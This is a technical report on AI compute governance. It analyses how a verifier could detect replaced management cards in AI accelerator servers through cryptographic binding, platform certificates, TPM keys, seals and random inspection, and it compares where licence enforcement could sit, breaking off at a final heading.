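If the customer can't find the login, the same support document allows an HPE engineer to install a new board and leave the customer to bind it later. A verifier therefore has to plan for a period when an honest operator's server has new hardware but no valid binding.

The first start after a replacement is also slow because the card and board take about 30 minutes to synchronise, according to an HPE advisory republished by BugZero (2025). The process is automatic and HPE offers no workaround. A verifier who expects evidence within seconds of a normal start would need a longer time limit after a repair. The delay is poor evidence of a new card, because a new board causes it too.

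Serial numbers can't establish which part changed, because a technician who replaces the board types the server's old serial number and product ID into the new board to match the label on the chassis. HPE's *Replace the system board on a server that has a server profile* gives the same rule for OneView, the company's management software, to make the transition smoother. Reusing these numbers is sensible for warranties and inventories, but the verifier should identify the board by a cryptographic key.

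### Whether binding reveals a replaced card

HPE claims only that binding lets the system detect an unauthorised replacement of the host board. A new HPE card is not yet bound to the board, so its check would presumably fail until someone binds it. The server would log the failure and either halt or start, depending on the policy. But this warning would come from the new card, and anyone with the login supplied with that card could clear it. The change requires no authorisation from the old card or the board.

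A card from another maker might not perform the check, because it wouldn't run iLO. HPE's procedures do not describe the board authenticating the card, or specify whether an HPE board would start with another maker's card. A buyer who needs to know should ask HPE and test an unbound card under both policies.

Whether the server halts or starts is a setting in iLO, which is on the card, so a new card may have factory settings until an administrator restores the old ones. HPE turns off SPDM checks of components such as option cards by default, and it is unclear from the guide whether this also affects the host board check. The verifier should confirm the policy after every card replacement.

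### What binding proves to an owner and to a regulator

Binding helps owners worried about intruders. Someone who swaps the board but has no administrator login can't make the new board pass, and the owner can set the server to halt if the check fails.

If the operator is under suspicion, a status of "Success" shows only that someone with sufficient privileges accepted the current card and board, not who accepted them or whether they are the original pair. HPE documents the status as a value that software can read from iLO, not as a signed statement naming both parts. Administrators can also clear the log that records failures, so the verifier would need its own copy of each entry, signed when the event occurs.

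The factory certificates in HPE's servers are better evidence, because re-binding doesn't renew them. According to HPE, replacing the system board invalidates several certificates, including the one for attestation with the TPM, and nobody can replace the factory-issued ones outside the factory. A separate iLO certificate remains valid because it contains the serial number of a circuit board, presumably the card. A verifier who recorded these certificates at delivery could therefore notice a new board even if its binding status was "Success". A new card would presumably have a different iLO certificate.

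A legitimate board repair permanently removes part of the server's factory identity, so the verifier needs a way to register the repaired server again. HPE includes certificates in iLO backups, so the verifier should ask for a signature on a new challenge instead of accepting a certificate alone.

Public documents give less detail about other makers. Lenovo's card replacement page lists only removal and installation, but it is an index page, so the omission doesn't show that Lenovo's servers lack binding. The Argus design, in which board authentication is optional, doesn't define a re-binding procedure. A regulator therefore can't assume that HPE's approach is typical.

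### A repair procedure that a third party could rely on

For governance, permission to re-bind should depend on the verifier's signature instead of the operator's login. The following proposal assumes that the host board has a protected checking chip that authenticates the card and controls the accelerators' power. The verifier signs a record for each pair:

record = board identity ‖ card identity ‖ sequence number

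The chip accepts the card only if

Verify(verifier's key, record, signature) = true
AND board identity = the chip's own board identity
AND card identity = identity that answered the challenge
AND sequence number ≥ highest number accepted so far

The sequence number increases with each repair, which prevents anyone from reusing the record for an earlier card. The operator can store and deliver the records but can't create them.

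A repair would then proceed as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Before a failure | Operator registers spare cards; verifier checks their identity and firmware | Verifier signs the list of approved spares |
| Card fails | Operator names the server, the failed card and the chosen spare | Operator signs the request |
| Permission to repair | Verifier's automated service checks that the spare is on the list | Service signs a temporary record for this pair |
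| Installation | Technician fits the spare; the board challenges it | Card signs its identity and firmware measurements; board signs the result |
| Approval | Verifier compares the result with the request and the list of accelerators | Verifier signs a permanent record |
| Closure | Operator returns, stores or destroys the old card | Whoever receives the card signs for it |

Registering spares in advance gets the slow work done before a server needs repair. When a card fails, an automated service can then issue the temporary record in seconds, at any hour. The record could expire after a set number of running hours, which the checking chip can count without a reliable calendar clock. The service should have a backup at another organisation, since an outage would otherwise stop every repair.

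The same procedure applies to a new host board, but the board must arrive with the verifier's public key already installed. The technician moves the accelerators from the old board to the new one, so the verifier should check that they are the same accelerators and that none is missing.

#### The old card

A card that no longer works as a BMC, perhaps because of a faulty network socket, may still have a working identity key. The verifier should cancel the failed card's pairing as soon as the replacement passes, but doesn't have to revoke the card's identity. After a repair, the operator can retest the card and return it to the approved spares.

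If the card goes back under warranty, the manufacturer can confirm its arrival, which gives the verifier a witness other than the operator. A recycling company could do the same for a destroyed card. If nobody can account for the card after, say, 30 days, the verifier should revoke its identity and record it as missing. A completely dead card can't answer a challenge, so the receiver has to identify it by its physical markings. This is weaker evidence, so the verifier should also look for operators who report unusually many dead cards.

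#### Resale

Selling a server should remove the seller's access without erasing the server's identity. HPE's secure-erase function, for example, deletes identities that the customer added but keeps the factory ones. HPE recommends it only for servers that an owner is retiring or repurposing, because it erases all data.

When a server is sold, the seller would notify the verifier and erase the server, and the buyer would create new credentials. The verifier would then sign a registration that names the new operator, while the pairing of card and board stays the same. Before paying, the buyer should be able to check whether the server has a valid registration or an unresolved failure. Otherwise an honest buyer could buy accelerators that won't start.

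Dealers often break servers into parts, so the verifier should register cards, boards and accelerators separately. If a server moves somewhere the rule doesn't apply, the verifier could sign a release that lets it run without the check. The release is hard to reverse, because the server might come back through another dealer. The checking chip should report that it has been released, and the verifier should require registration before the server returns to a controlled data centre.

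### Responding to a failed check

HPE's two policies correspond to the mildest and strictest responses in this table. A governance scheme could use two others between them.

| Response | What happens to the server | Cost if the card was acceptable | Cost if the card was uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | Runs normally while the verifier investigates | Staff time | Full use of the accelerators without governance until someone acts |
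| Restrict | Runs for a limited time or with fewer accelerators | Some lost computing | Limited use without governance |
| Exclude | Starts, but cannot join the approved cluster or obtain a new licence | Lost computing for cluster jobs | Use as a stand-alone machine, unless something enforces the licence |
| Disable | Accelerators or the whole server stay off | All computing on the server, and perhaps a larger job that depends on it | Little, if the board enforces the block |

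The response should depend on what failed. If an approved spare with the right firmware is in the wrong server, a technician has probably taken the wrong card from the shelf, and the server can run under restrictions for a few days while the operator corrects the record. A short grace period is also justified if the card runs firmware that the verifier approved last year but no longer accepts, unless that firmware has a flaw that lets someone forge measurements. If a card can't prove an approved identity, the verifier has no evidence of what it runs, so the accelerators should stay off, but the host may start so that technicians can diagnose the fault.

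The costs give a rough rule for the remaining cases. Let p be the probability that a failed check involves an uncontrolled card. Disabling the server is cheaper on average than admitting it if

p × cost of wrong acceptance > (1 − p) × cost of wrong refusal

which means

p > cost of wrong refusal ÷ (cost of wrong refusal + cost of wrong acceptance)

The operator bears the loss when a legitimate replacement card is refused, but most of the harm from accepting an uncontrolled substitute falls on others, so an operator that chooses the policy will tend to make it too lenient. The regulator has the opposite incentive, to be too strict, and should pay for delays that its mistakes cause, or at least publish how often they happen.

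### Example: 10,000 servers

All of the figures in this example are assumptions, except HPE's 30-minute first start. An operator has 10,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and technicians replace 1% of the cards each year:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 legitimate replacements a year

This is about two a week. The slow first start would take up 50 server-hours a year in total, which is negligible for a fleet of this size.

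Suppose the operator also installs five uncontrolled cards. An alarm that detects every new card would go off 105 times, and only 4.8% of those alarms would be for uncontrolled cards. Now suppose that 95 of the 100 legitimate replacements match a signed repair record and the other five don't because of mistakes, such as installing the wrong spare. The uncontrolled cards can't match because they have no approved identity key. The operator would then have ten cases to investigate, and half of them would be uncontrolled cards.

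Whether to disable a server immediately depends on its work. If an accelerator-hour is worth $2, a wrongful two-day shutdown of one server costs

48 hours × 8 accelerators × $2 = $768

If the regulator puts the harm from an uncontrolled server at $50,000, disabling the server is worthwhile when p exceeds 768 ÷ 50,768, or 1.5%. The simple alarm, at 4.8%, is enough to justify that. But if the shutdown also stops a job on 1,000 servers for an hour, the total cost is about $16,800, which raises the threshold to 25%. The simple alarm is then no longer enough, but a failure to match the repair records, at 50%, still is. The $50,000 is the least certain figure, since the harm from one uncontrolled server probably depends on how many others there are.

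If each server restarts once a month, the fleet performs 120,000 checks a year. A false failure rate of 0.1% would produce 120 false alarms, more than the number of cards replaced. An automatic retry would remove most failures caused by brief communication errors, but not those caused by faulty firmware or an outdated list of measurements. A pilot should therefore measure the failure rate on unchanged servers before the regulator allows the check to disable anything.

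Grace periods need a limit on the number of servers as well as on time. With 100 legitimate replacements a year and seven days of grace after each, an average of 1.9 servers would be in a grace period at any moment:

100 × 7 ÷ 365 = 1.9

If failures are independent, the chance of finding more than six at once is about 0.4%. The verifier could therefore allow six at a time and review any further request before granting it. Failures in a defective batch of cards would not be independent, and dozens could occur in the same week. The manufacturer could then send the verifier a signed list of the affected serial numbers, and the verifier could raise the limit for those cards only.

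## Finding a swap through records, other chips and inspection

If the host board can't authenticate the card cryptographically, a verifier can still check records and other chips for signs of a swap, or inspect the server. This evidence is weaker because most of it identifies something near the card rather than the card itself, or depends on data that the operator can change. A verifier can make it more reliable by keeping its own copies of the data, comparing several sources and inspecting a random sample of servers.

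| Evidence | What it records | Location | Who can change it | Substitution it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and FRU records | Maker, model and serial number | Memory on the card and board; operator's inventory | Anyone who can write to the memory or inventory | A card with the expected number; altered firmware |
| Management log | Events that the BMC detects | BMC, plus any remote copy | Administrators, except for copies outside their control | Events that only the previous card logged |
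| Intrusion switch | Opening of the chassis | Usually the card | Whoever controls the card | Firmware installed over the network |
| Seals and locks | Physical access | Card, TPM module or chassis | Anyone with matching seals or tools | Firmware installed over the network |
| TPM identity key | Identity of one TPM | Inside the TPM | Nobody can edit the key, but a technician may be able to move the TPM | A new card that carries the old TPM |
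| Network identity | Key with which the BMC joins a network | BMC or TPM | Operator, except for factory keys | Altered firmware on the same card |
| Platform certificate | Server's parts when it left the factory | BMC, TPM or maker's database | Only the issuer can sign a new version | Changes to anything the certificate does not list |

### Serial numbers and logs

Serial numbers are easy to collect and useful for finding honest mistakes, such as a spare that a technician forgot to register. They are poor evidence against a dishonest operator, who can edit the inventory and may be able to write to the memory chips. Some fields don't identify an individual part. For example, the Argus BMC firmware identifies a motherboard by its product name, which is presumably the same on every board of that model.

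A serial number is more useful if someone other than the operator has a record of it. The manufacturer knows which cards it shipped to each customer, and a warranty centre knows which ones came back. If the operator lists a card that the manufacturer never made or that a recycler has already destroyed, the verifier knows which server to investigate.

The management log is stored on the card, so a replacement card has its own log. The verifier should therefore keep numbered copies of the entries. If entry 3 follows entry 4,812 from the same server, someone has either cleared the log or replaced the card, and the verifier can ask for the repair record.

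HPE (2024) describes Server Configuration Lock, which stores a digital fingerprint of the server in the TPM or other permanent memory. At start-up, it checks for changes to memory modules, processors, PCIe devices, security settings and firmware versions. If it finds a change, the server won't finish starting until an administrator enters a password. The list doesn't include the management card, although a new card might show up as a change in firmware version. The customer receives the password at delivery and could enter it after a swap, so a regulator would also need a copy of the log.

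### The Argus intrusion signal

A chassis intrusion switch detects when someone opens the server. In the Argus design, the switch is on the host board and sends its signal through the connector to the card. The signal is high while the cover is closed and low while it is open. On the card, the signal goes either to the BMC or to a latch, a circuit that keeps the event recorded after the cover closes. A battery on the host board powers this circuit, so even when the server has no other power, the card can record an opening in its SRAM, a type of memory that needs continuous power.

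The card's internal lock makes the switch more useful. Nguyen and colleagues intend the lock to stop anyone from pulling the card out of the rear of the server without opening the chassis. To remove a card, a technician opens the cover, pulls up a tab on the rail, undoes a screw on the card's faceplate and slides the card out. In a normal replacement, opening the cover therefore triggers the switch while the old card is still in place.

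But the record of that opening leaves the server with the old card. It might also be lost, because the battery that powers the SRAM stays on the host board. The new card might detect an open cover when someone inserts it, but the verifier can't rely on an unknown card to report this. The signal is also optional, so some servers built to the specification may have no intrusion record at all.

A better design would count openings in a small chip on the host board that the card can read but not reset. The chip would sign the count together with a new challenge from the verifier, who could then calculate

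unexplained openings = current count − count at the last inspection − openings in repair records

The verifier could also ask for immediate alerts. iLO, HPE's BMC, records each time the access panel opens or closes, even if the server is off. Administrators can have these events sent to a remote log, a network monitoring system or an email address. Nothing that later happens to the card can change or erase an alert the verifier has already received. The alerts depend on the card and its network connection, so the verifier still has to investigate servers that stop sending messages.

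Technicians also open servers to replace memory and other parts, so most openings will have nothing to do with the card. An opening alone is therefore weak evidence of a swap, but the switch helps the verifier decide which servers to examine.

### Seals and locks

A seal on the card gives more specific evidence than a switch on the cover, because the seal would stay intact when a technician replaced a memory module. The Argus faceplate screw is accessible from outside the chassis, so an inspector could check a seal over it without opening the server or switching it off. Another seal could cover the tamper-proof screw that holds the TPM module, but the inspector would have to open the server to see it.

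The verifier should supply the seals, give each one a unique number and photograph it in place. If the operator had a stock of blank seals, an intact seal would prove little. A broken seal doesn't show when or why someone broke it, so a repair procedure should require the technician to photograph the old seal and fit a numbered replacement.

Locks mainly slow people down. The operator's own technicians need to be able to open them and would normally have the special tool for a tamper-proof screw.

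### The Argus TPM

Every TPM has an endorsement key, a unique key pair that the manufacturer installs. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that the key's certificate lets a verifier trace the TPM's signed evidence to a trusted issuer.

On Argus, the TPM is on a removable module attached to the card, so its key identifies the TPM and not the card or board around it. An honest technician may move the module to a replacement card because a TPM can store the key that unlocks the server's encrypted drives. A remote check would then find the same TPM in a server with a new card. If the technician instead replaced a failed TPM, the check would find a new key although the card hadn't changed.

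The verifier can distinguish these cases if it also requests the identity key of the card's root of trust:

| TPM key | Root-of-trust key | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change to either part; firmware still needs a check |
| Same | Different | New card with the old TPM module |
| Different | Same | New TPM module on the old card |
| Different | Different | New card and new TPM, or an answer from another server |

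The Argus BMC also receives a signal that shows whether a TPM module is present. Like the presence pins on the main connector, this signal doesn't identify the part.

HPE says the TPM for its older Gen10 and Gen10 Plus servers becomes a permanent part of the system board after installation, and that tamper protection prevents anyone from moving it to another server. The TPM's key is therefore good evidence of which board is in the server, but it would not reveal a new management card, because the TPM would stay on the board. A verifier who wants to identify both parts needs a key fixed to each.

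Someone also has to certify where the TPM is. Rezabek and colleagues use TPM evidence to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a particular cloud provider's data centre. They assume that the provider issues the TPM's certificate, protects the hardware and would not risk its reputation by tampering with its own machines. These assumptions are reasonable when a customer wants to know whether a service runs in a well-known cloud. In a governance check, the provider may be the operator under suspicion, so the verifier or an independent manufacturer should confirm which card and board the TPM is on and then certify it.

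The TPM's record of start-up software cannot replace this. On Argus, the host sends commands to the TPM, so the record presumably covers the host's software and not the BMC firmware. Different machines running the same software can also produce the same measurements. Rezabek and colleagues found that the value covering a virtual machine's firmware was not unique enough to identify a particular host.

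### Network identity

A BMC can use a cryptographic key to identify itself when it joins a network. Hitachi Vantara's *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security Reference Guide* (2025) describes this for servers that use HPE's iLO. The network can require the BMC to authenticate under IEEE 802.1X, a standard for controlling access to network ports, before accepting other traffic from it.

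These servers have several factory keys, some in iLO and others in the TPM, and their certificates identify different things. Certificates with "System" in their name contain the chassis serial number and identify the whole server. Those with "PCA" in their name identify the circuit board that carries iLO and the TPM, which is presumably the DC-SCM on servers that have one. Hitachi Vantara recommends the System certificates for nearly all purposes because they work with more software. To detect a card swap, a verifier should also request the PCA certificate, since it identifies the part that changes.

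Customers can also add their own keys, so the operator could give a new card a network identity that the operator's network accepts. A regulator should check the factory certificate instead and keep the result on the regulator's own server.

Network switches provide a little more evidence. The Argus card has a dedicated Ethernet port for the BMC, so the switch at the other end can record when the link went down and which identity then appeared on the port. The operator usually controls the switch, so the record is most useful when it conflicts with the operator's account of a repair.

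### How manufacturers make and check platform certificates

A platform certificate is a signed list of the parts in a server. The Trusted Computing Group, which also defines the TPM, published version 2.1 of the certificate format in January 2026. Each entry can include the part's maker, model and serial number, and the network addresses of its adapters. The group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) provides standard codes for types of parts, so software from different companies can read the list.

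The manufacturer usually issues the certificate, because it knows what it put in the server. In one process Intel describes, factory equipment collects data about the parts during production and sends it to Intel, which signs it at a secure facility. Intel then puts the signed files in a database where customers can download them with a verification tool.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) ties the platform certificate to the server's serial number and its TPM's endorsement-key certificate. It also allows a part to have its own certificate, which the server's certificate can reference. A card maker could issue a certificate listing the root of trust and TPM on each DC-SCM, and the server maker could reference that certificate. The verifier would then know which card the server left the factory with and which chips the card contained.

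A delta certificate records changes made after delivery by listing what was added or removed. A repair company could issue one after replacing a card. But the Trusted Computing Group points out that anyone can issue a platform certificate. Each verifier therefore has to decide which issuers it trusts. A regulator should accept only delta certificates issued by itself or by repairers it has approved, because otherwise the operator could certify its own substitution.

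#### The checking procedure

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) is guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, on using such evidence to check computers for tampering in the supply chain. Under the guide's definition, which Eclypsium quotes, a device has integrity if it is genuine and every change to it was authorised and expected. For a governance check, the verifier as well as the owner would have to authorise changes to the card.

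HPE's Platform Certificate Verification Tool is an open-source program for making the comparison. HPE (2023) demonstrates the procedure:

1. An administrator starts the server from a disk image, which iLO presents as a virtual drive.
2. The software downloads the platform certificate from iLO and the certificates for the server's identity and attestation keys.
3. It makes a list of the hardware now in the server.
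4. It compares this list with the platform certificate.
5. It verifies the signatures and traces each certificate to a trusted issuer.

In the demonstration, someone replaces a hard disk and runs the tool again. The component check now returns "Invalid", and the tool reports that the original disk is missing and the new one isn't in the certificate. HPE's security guide advises customers to investigate whether such a change was expected, since the tool can't distinguish a repair from tampering.

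A replacement card should produce a similar result if the certificate lists the card, but HPE demonstrates this only with a disk. A buyer should therefore ask for a sample certificate and check that it lists the card and its root of trust. The tool gets the certificate from iLO, which is on the card in a server with a DC-SCM. iLO doesn't let users change or delete the certificate, but anyone who removes the card removes the certificate with it. The verifier should therefore save a copy at delivery. The copy is as good as the original because it carries the manufacturer's signature.

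Other makers store the platform certificate elsewhere. ZPE Systems' *How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024) describes retrieving it from the TPM's memory. On a card like Argus, a certificate stored there would move with the TPM module.

The signature protects the factory list, but not the list of parts the software finds today. An inspector should therefore start the server from a trusted copy of the tool, and a remote verifier needs evidence of which software produced the result. Independent tools can help. Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates*, for example, uses a verifier that the US Department of Defense developed. Customers have to order Dell's certificate option with the computer, so a regulator should make the certificate a condition of purchase.

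### An inspection procedure

The verifier can combine these sources in five stages.

**Baseline at delivery.** An inspector records the identities of the host board, card, root of trust, TPM and accelerators, along with the card's firmware measurements. The inspector also saves the platform certificate, photographs both sides of the card and fits the seals. These records have to match the manufacturer's, because a card that was already a substitute at delivery would match its own baseline in every later check. The operator and the inspector both sign the baseline, and each keeps a copy.

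**Remote comparison.** The verifier regularly requests the identities and measurements, using a new challenge each time, and compares them with the baseline and any approved repairs. It also checks for missing answers, gaps in the logs and identities that appear in more than one server. Any server with an unexplained difference goes on the inspection list.

**Random selection.** The verifier adds servers chosen at random from the full register to the inspection list, and tells the operator which ones as late as practical. The register has to be complete, because a server missing from it cannot be chosen for inspection. To check this, the verifier should compare the register with the manufacturers' sales records and with the number of servers in the building.

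In a physical examination, the inspector confirms the server's location and checks the seal on the card. With the host off and all other network cables unplugged, the inspector can connect a laptop directly to the card's Ethernet port and send a challenge. This makes it much harder to mistake an answer from another machine for one from this card. The inspector then disconnects the power, removes the card and compares it with the photographs. A few cards should go to a laboratory, which can read the flash memory and examine the chips.

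When a check finds a mismatch, the verifier first looks for a repair record or a mistake in the baseline. If neither explains it, the card goes into a sealed bag whose number both sides record, and a laboratory examines the card. The operator should receive the findings and have a chance to respond. A confirmed substitute is a reason to inspect other servers of the same model and any that the same technicians repaired.

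### How many servers to inspect

Suppose that 50 of an operator's 10,000 servers have substituted cards, and that an inspection always recognises one. Let N be the number of servers, K the number with substituted cards and n the number that the verifier inspects. The chance of finding at least one substitute is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When K is small compared with N, this is close to

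P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

With 580 inspections, the result is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.95

About 580 random inspections therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute, and on average would find 2.9 of the 50. If they find none, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 50 servers have substituted cards, but not that there are none. At an assumed 45 minutes each, the inspections would take 435 hours, or about 11 weeks for one person.

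Inspectors will sometimes fail to recognise a substitute. If r is the probability that they recognise one in front of them, the formula becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − r × n/N)^K

With 580 inspections, the chance of finding at least one falls to 91% if r is 0.8 and to 77% if r is 0.5. To restore it to 95%, the verifier has to divide the number of inspections by r, approximately:

| Substituted cards among 10,000 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
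|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 75 | 120 |
| 50 | 580 | 725 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 4,510 | 5,630 | 9,010 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Not possible in one round | Not possible in one round |

Random inspection detects widespread substitution efficiently, but it takes many inspections to find only a few substitutes. To find a single substitute card, the verifier has to rely mainly on remote evidence that covers every server.

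The table assumes that inspectors' mistakes are independent, which may be wrong if all the substitutes are of one type. For example, an inspector who relies on appearance would miss every substitute that is the approved model with different firmware, so checking more servers wouldn't help. It is better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as a cryptographic challenge, a physical examination and a laboratory test.

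The verifier should also measure r by giving inspectors a mixture of approved and substituted cards in a trial. If they correctly identify 59 substitutes in a row, the verifier can be 95% confident that r is at least 0.95 for cards of that kind, because a lower value would produce such a run less than 5% of the time:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

The same trial would show how often inspectors wrongly suspect an approved card. If they did so 1% of the time, 580 inspections would produce about six false alarms, twice the number of real substitutes inspectors would find on average. A laboratory should therefore confirm each suspected substitute before the regulator penalises anyone.

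The verifier can spread the work over a year by inspecting 50 servers a month. Each month's sample should come from the whole register, including servers already inspected, so that any server could be inspected in any month. If the 50 substitutes stay in place all year and inspectors always recognise them, the chance of finding at least one is again about 95%. If they are in place for only one month, the chance is 22%. Signed remote evidence after every restart protects better against such short substitutions.

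## Deciding whether a governance function belongs on the card

Whether a governance function belongs on the card depends on what information the card can get about the AI accelerators and whether it can stop them. In current servers, a management controller can switch off the whole machine, but it has little documented control over individual accelerators. Some accelerators can sign evidence about themselves without the controller's help. The card is therefore a good place to carry and cross-check evidence, but it shouldn't be the only place where licences are checked.

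### What a management controller can reach in a GPU server

The DGX GB200 is a rack with 72 GPUs, the chips most AI systems use as accelerators. According to NVIDIA's user guide, the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Each tray also has a BMC and a second controller called the Host Management Controller (HMC). The guide describes the BMC as a module and doesn't mention the DC-SCM standard, but it still shows what a management card could reach in such a server.

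An administrator can use the BMC to switch the host on or off, cut its power without waiting for the operating system, or simulate unplugging the tray. These commands act on a whole tray, so a licence check that used them would have to stop all four GPUs and both CPUs even if only one GPU's licence had expired.

Finer control goes through the host's operating system. Lenovo's *Management options*, for a similar system, assigns inventory and firmware updates to the BMC but GPU management to nvidia-smi, a program that runs on the host. The BMC can read temperatures and power draw, which show how hard a server is working but not what it is computing.

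The BMC also delivers firmware to the accelerators. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* explains that on another system, the DGX B300, an administrator updates every component of the GPU tray by sending one file to the BMC. But in the GB200's network switch trays, a separate root of trust checks new firmware that arrives through the BMC, according to NVIDIA's switch manual. If the accelerators have similar protection, a substituted card could withhold an update but couldn't install firmware of its own.

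Moving a governance function to the HMC would leave the verifier with a second card to authenticate. The HMC is closer to the GPUs and has its own root of trust, but NVIDIA's commands for it go to the BMC's network address, so a substituted BMC could block or change unsigned messages between the HMC and a verifier. The HMC can also be a replaceable part. In Lenovo's *Remove HMC module*, a technician disconnects its cables and loosens two thumbscrews. *Install HMC module* adds that the replacement may need a firmware update.

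### Whether the accelerators run without the card

A server that follows the Argus sequence won't start with an empty card slot, because the board waits for the card's enable signal and the host normally waits for its power grant. NVIDIA's guide doesn't specify what a GB200 tray does without its BMC module, but the tray probably wouldn't start, because the normal start-up procedure uses the BMC to power on the host.

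The GB200's GPUs would probably still run if the card were present but could not send reports because the BMC's network cable was unplugged. The GB200 has a setting that powers the host on automatically when electricity returns, and the guide lists no requirement for the BMC to contact an outside service first.

The effect of a BMC failure on a running host is less certain. NVIDIA provides separate resets for the BMC, the HMC and the host, and warns that a forced HMC restart could restart the host or lose data. It gives no such specific warning for a BMC reset, which suggests a running job can survive a short BMC outage. This doesn't show how the server would behave if the BMC never recovered, and the maker might have the server slow or stop the GPUs to prevent overheating.

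A regulator should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate how the exact server model behaves with no card, with a card that has no network connection, and with a card whose BMC has stopped. Until then, it is safest to assume that the accelerators keep running when reports are missing.

### What each function needs from the card

Four functions come up repeatedly in proposals for governing AI hardware. They depend on the card to different degrees.

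| Function | What the card could provide | What a substituted card could cost the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory reporting | A list of the accelerators in the server | Missing reports, or false ones if the accelerators don't sign them |
| Location evidence | Signed replies to messages from known places | Missing reports; the old card could also give a false location for the accelerators |
| Usage metering | Power readings and running hours | Missing or false reports, and any history that exists only on the old card |
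| Refusal to run without a licence | Control of the host's power | Lost enforcement for the whole server |

#### Inventory reporting

A management card already lists the server's parts, so inventory reporting needs little new hardware. But the card may not be able to list every part before the host starts. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, the company's BMC doesn't list the GPU board of an HGX H100 server while the server is off. To decide whether to let that server run, the card would have to rely on an earlier count of the accelerators, or power on the host for a few minutes, count them and switch the host off if the number was wrong.

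Each accelerator should sign its own identity together with a new challenge from the verifier. A substituted card could then leave out an accelerator but couldn't invent one. The verifier could find omissions by comparing the signed identities with delivery records.

#### Location evidence

One way to check location is to measure how long a device takes to answer a signed challenge. No signal travels faster than light, or about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

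maximum distance = 300 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the device is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several places narrow down its location. Signing time limits the precision, as it does in a timing test between board and card. A 20-millisecond signature adds 3,000 kilometres to the maximum distance.

The result also applies only to the device that holds the signing key. Locating a card in an approved data centre does not show that the accelerators are still there. The accelerator should therefore sign the location reply itself. NVIDIA's location feature appears to take this approach. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes an optional software update that uses security functions in the GPU.

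#### Usage metering

The card could estimate usage from power. If power rises in proportion to work,

share of full use = (average power − idle power) ÷ (full power − idle power)

Suppose a server with eight accelerators draws 1 kW when idle and 8 kW at full load, and averages 5.2 kW for 30 days. Its share of full use is 0.6, which corresponds to

0.6 × 8 accelerators × 720 hours = 3,456 accelerator-hours

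This is useful for finding a server that runs all month although the operator has declared it idle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 governance mechanisms, points out that it can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. The review describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but these also used network traffic and measurements from inside the accelerators. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

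Better metering needs a counter in the accelerator. Ansari reports that RAND, a US research organisation, found that NVIDIA's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. RAND suggests that extra logic could set a maximum that depends on a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined operator, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

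#### Refusal to run without a licence

When someone replaces the card, its reports stop, which at least alerts the verifier. But any enforcement that ran on the old card, such as a licence check, no longer restricts the server.

Suppose the verifier notices a missing report after one day and takes seven more to inspect the server. Eight accelerators could run without control for

8 accelerators × 8 days × 24 hours = 1,536 accelerator-hours

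A licence check on the card would still catch an honest operator who forgot to renew, but enforcing the licence against a dishonest operator requires something that stays in the server.

### Four places for the function

| Placement | Retrofit to deployed machines | Resistance to card replacement | Repair | Added cost | Owner's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card alone | New firmware or a new card | Low | Easy | Low | High, because the owner can choose another card |
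| Card and a check on the host board | Usually needs a new board | High while the accelerators stay on that board | Each new card needs approval | A checking chip and power control on every board | Owner must use approved cards |
| Accelerator requires fresh evidence from the card | Possible through firmware only if the chip has the right security features | High, even on another board | Accelerators stop if an approved card is unavailable for too long | Mainly development and support | Owner must use approved cards |
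| Accelerator alone | Reporting is possible on some models; strong enforcement needs new chips | Card replacement has no direct effect | Easy for the card, expensive for the accelerator | High development cost | Free choice of card, but less control over the accelerator |

#### The card alone

The best argument for using the card is that a regulator could introduce card firmware fairly quickly on servers whose makers support it. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into accelerators would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Card firmware could collect reports in the meantime.

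Putting an enforcement function on the card suits an operator who wants to comply. A company might use it to prevent its own staff from starting servers without permission.

#### The card and the host board

A protected check on the host board would keep the accelerators off until an approved card was present. How well this would work depends on how the accelerators attach to the board. In a GB200 tray, each host board carries one CPU and two GPUs, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300*. The check would be hard to separate from those GPUs, but adding it to existing trays would mean replacing their most expensive boards.

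The DGX B300 has separate trays for the GPUs and the motherboard. A new motherboard would be a cheaper way to add the check, but someone could connect the GPU tray to a motherboard that lacked it. The verifier would need to track the GPU trays or make the GPUs check the board.

#### The accelerator and the card

An accelerator could keep working only while it receives fresh evidence from an approved card:

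run = valid signature from an approved card AND time since last challenge < limit

The signed evidence should name the accelerator, so that evidence for one server can't satisfy another. The time limit also caps the accelerator-hours that can be lost after a substitution. For eight accelerators, the cap is 192 accelerator-hours with a 24-hour limit and eight with a one-hour limit, compared with 1,536 in the card-only example.

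However, shorter limits cause more disruption. If 0.5% of the cards in a fleet of 10,000 servers fail each month and every repair takes between one and 24 hours, a one-hour limit would stop 50 servers a month, and a 24-hour limit would stop none. The designer could use the longer limit and ask for hourly reports, so that the verifier learns of a missing card well before the accelerators stop.

Putting a governance function on the card makes sense when the card has information the accelerator lacks, such as the board's identity or how many other accelerators are present. If the accelerator needs only a signed licence, requiring evidence from the card adds a point of failure. The licence could arrive through the card, the host or a technician's laptop, because the accelerator can detect any change by checking the signature.

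#### The accelerator alone

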